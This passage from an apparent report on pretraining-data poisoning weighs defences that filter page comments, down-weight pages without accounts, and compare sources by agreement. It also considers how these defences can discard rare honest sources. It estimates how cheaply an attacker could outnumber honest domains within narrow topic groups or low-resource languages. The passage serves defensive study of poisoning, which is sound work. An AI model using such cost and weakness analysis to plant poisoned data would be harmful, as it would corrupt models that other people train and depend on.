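- Text extraction could remove comments, or apply stricter filters to them than to the rest of the page.
- Developers could give less weight to pages that let anyone post without an account.
- They could compare copies of a page from different crawls and flag it when new comments have appeared.

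The first proposal addresses an attack that whole-website methods can't handle. It may also be practical, because 85 per cent of the pages on which Graf and colleagues found comments use WordPress, so recognizing WordPress comment sections would cover most cases. It assumes that the software can tell comments from a page's own text, and it loses any useful information in honest comments.

The second proposal would affect less than 1 per cent of crawled pages, because few pages have comments and most of those require an account. An attacker could respond by opening accounts elsewhere. The third proposal would also flag honest websites with lively discussions, so new comments justify at most a closer look.

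### The cost to unusual honest sources

When a claim appears in only one source, methods that rely on agreement can't easily distinguish a lie from a fact. If a village's history appears on a single website, only one of 500 models learns it, and the other 499 outvote that model. Narang and colleagues' method would also reject the history, because their second assumption is that wanted behaviour has more support than unwanted behaviour.

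Konstantinov and Lampert's experiments with product reviews show how a learner can lose honest data in this way. The learner had to judge whether reviews of a book were positive, using 100 trusted reviews of that book and 100 reviews of each of ten other products. The method relied less on the other products' reviews when more of those products were not books but things like USB drives. When none of the ten was a book, the method did about as well as training on the trusted reviews alone. Ignoring the other reviews made sense for judging book reviews, but a general model that ignored them would learn little about USB drives.

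One solution is to compare sources only with others on the same topic. In another experiment, Konstantinov and Lampert used reviews of 957 products and gave the learner trusted reviews of each product in turn. The average error was 28.9 per cent, compared with 30.1 per cent using only the trusted reviews and 31.2 per cent with merged training. *Olmo 3* similarly sets a separate quality threshold for each topic, so a forum post about gardening isn't judged against an encyclopedia article about physics.

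However, smaller groups are easier to take over. If the 33.1 million registered domains were spread evenly over 24 topics, each topic would have about 1.4 million, and an attacker would need more than that to outnumber the honest ones. Dividing each topic further into 24 formats, such as news articles or product pages, would leave about 57,000 domains per group. At $10 per domain, matching that number would cost about $570,000. Graf and colleagues expect a similar problem in languages with little text online, where an attacker can more easily supply a large share of the text.

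Source names partly avoid this trade-off because they let the developer keep unusual websites in the corpus. Gao and colleagues found that the names of small websites were useful too. When they kept only the most common domain names and labelled all other documents "unknown", the model lost about a third of the improvement. But using source names this way also keeps small hostile websites in the corpus.
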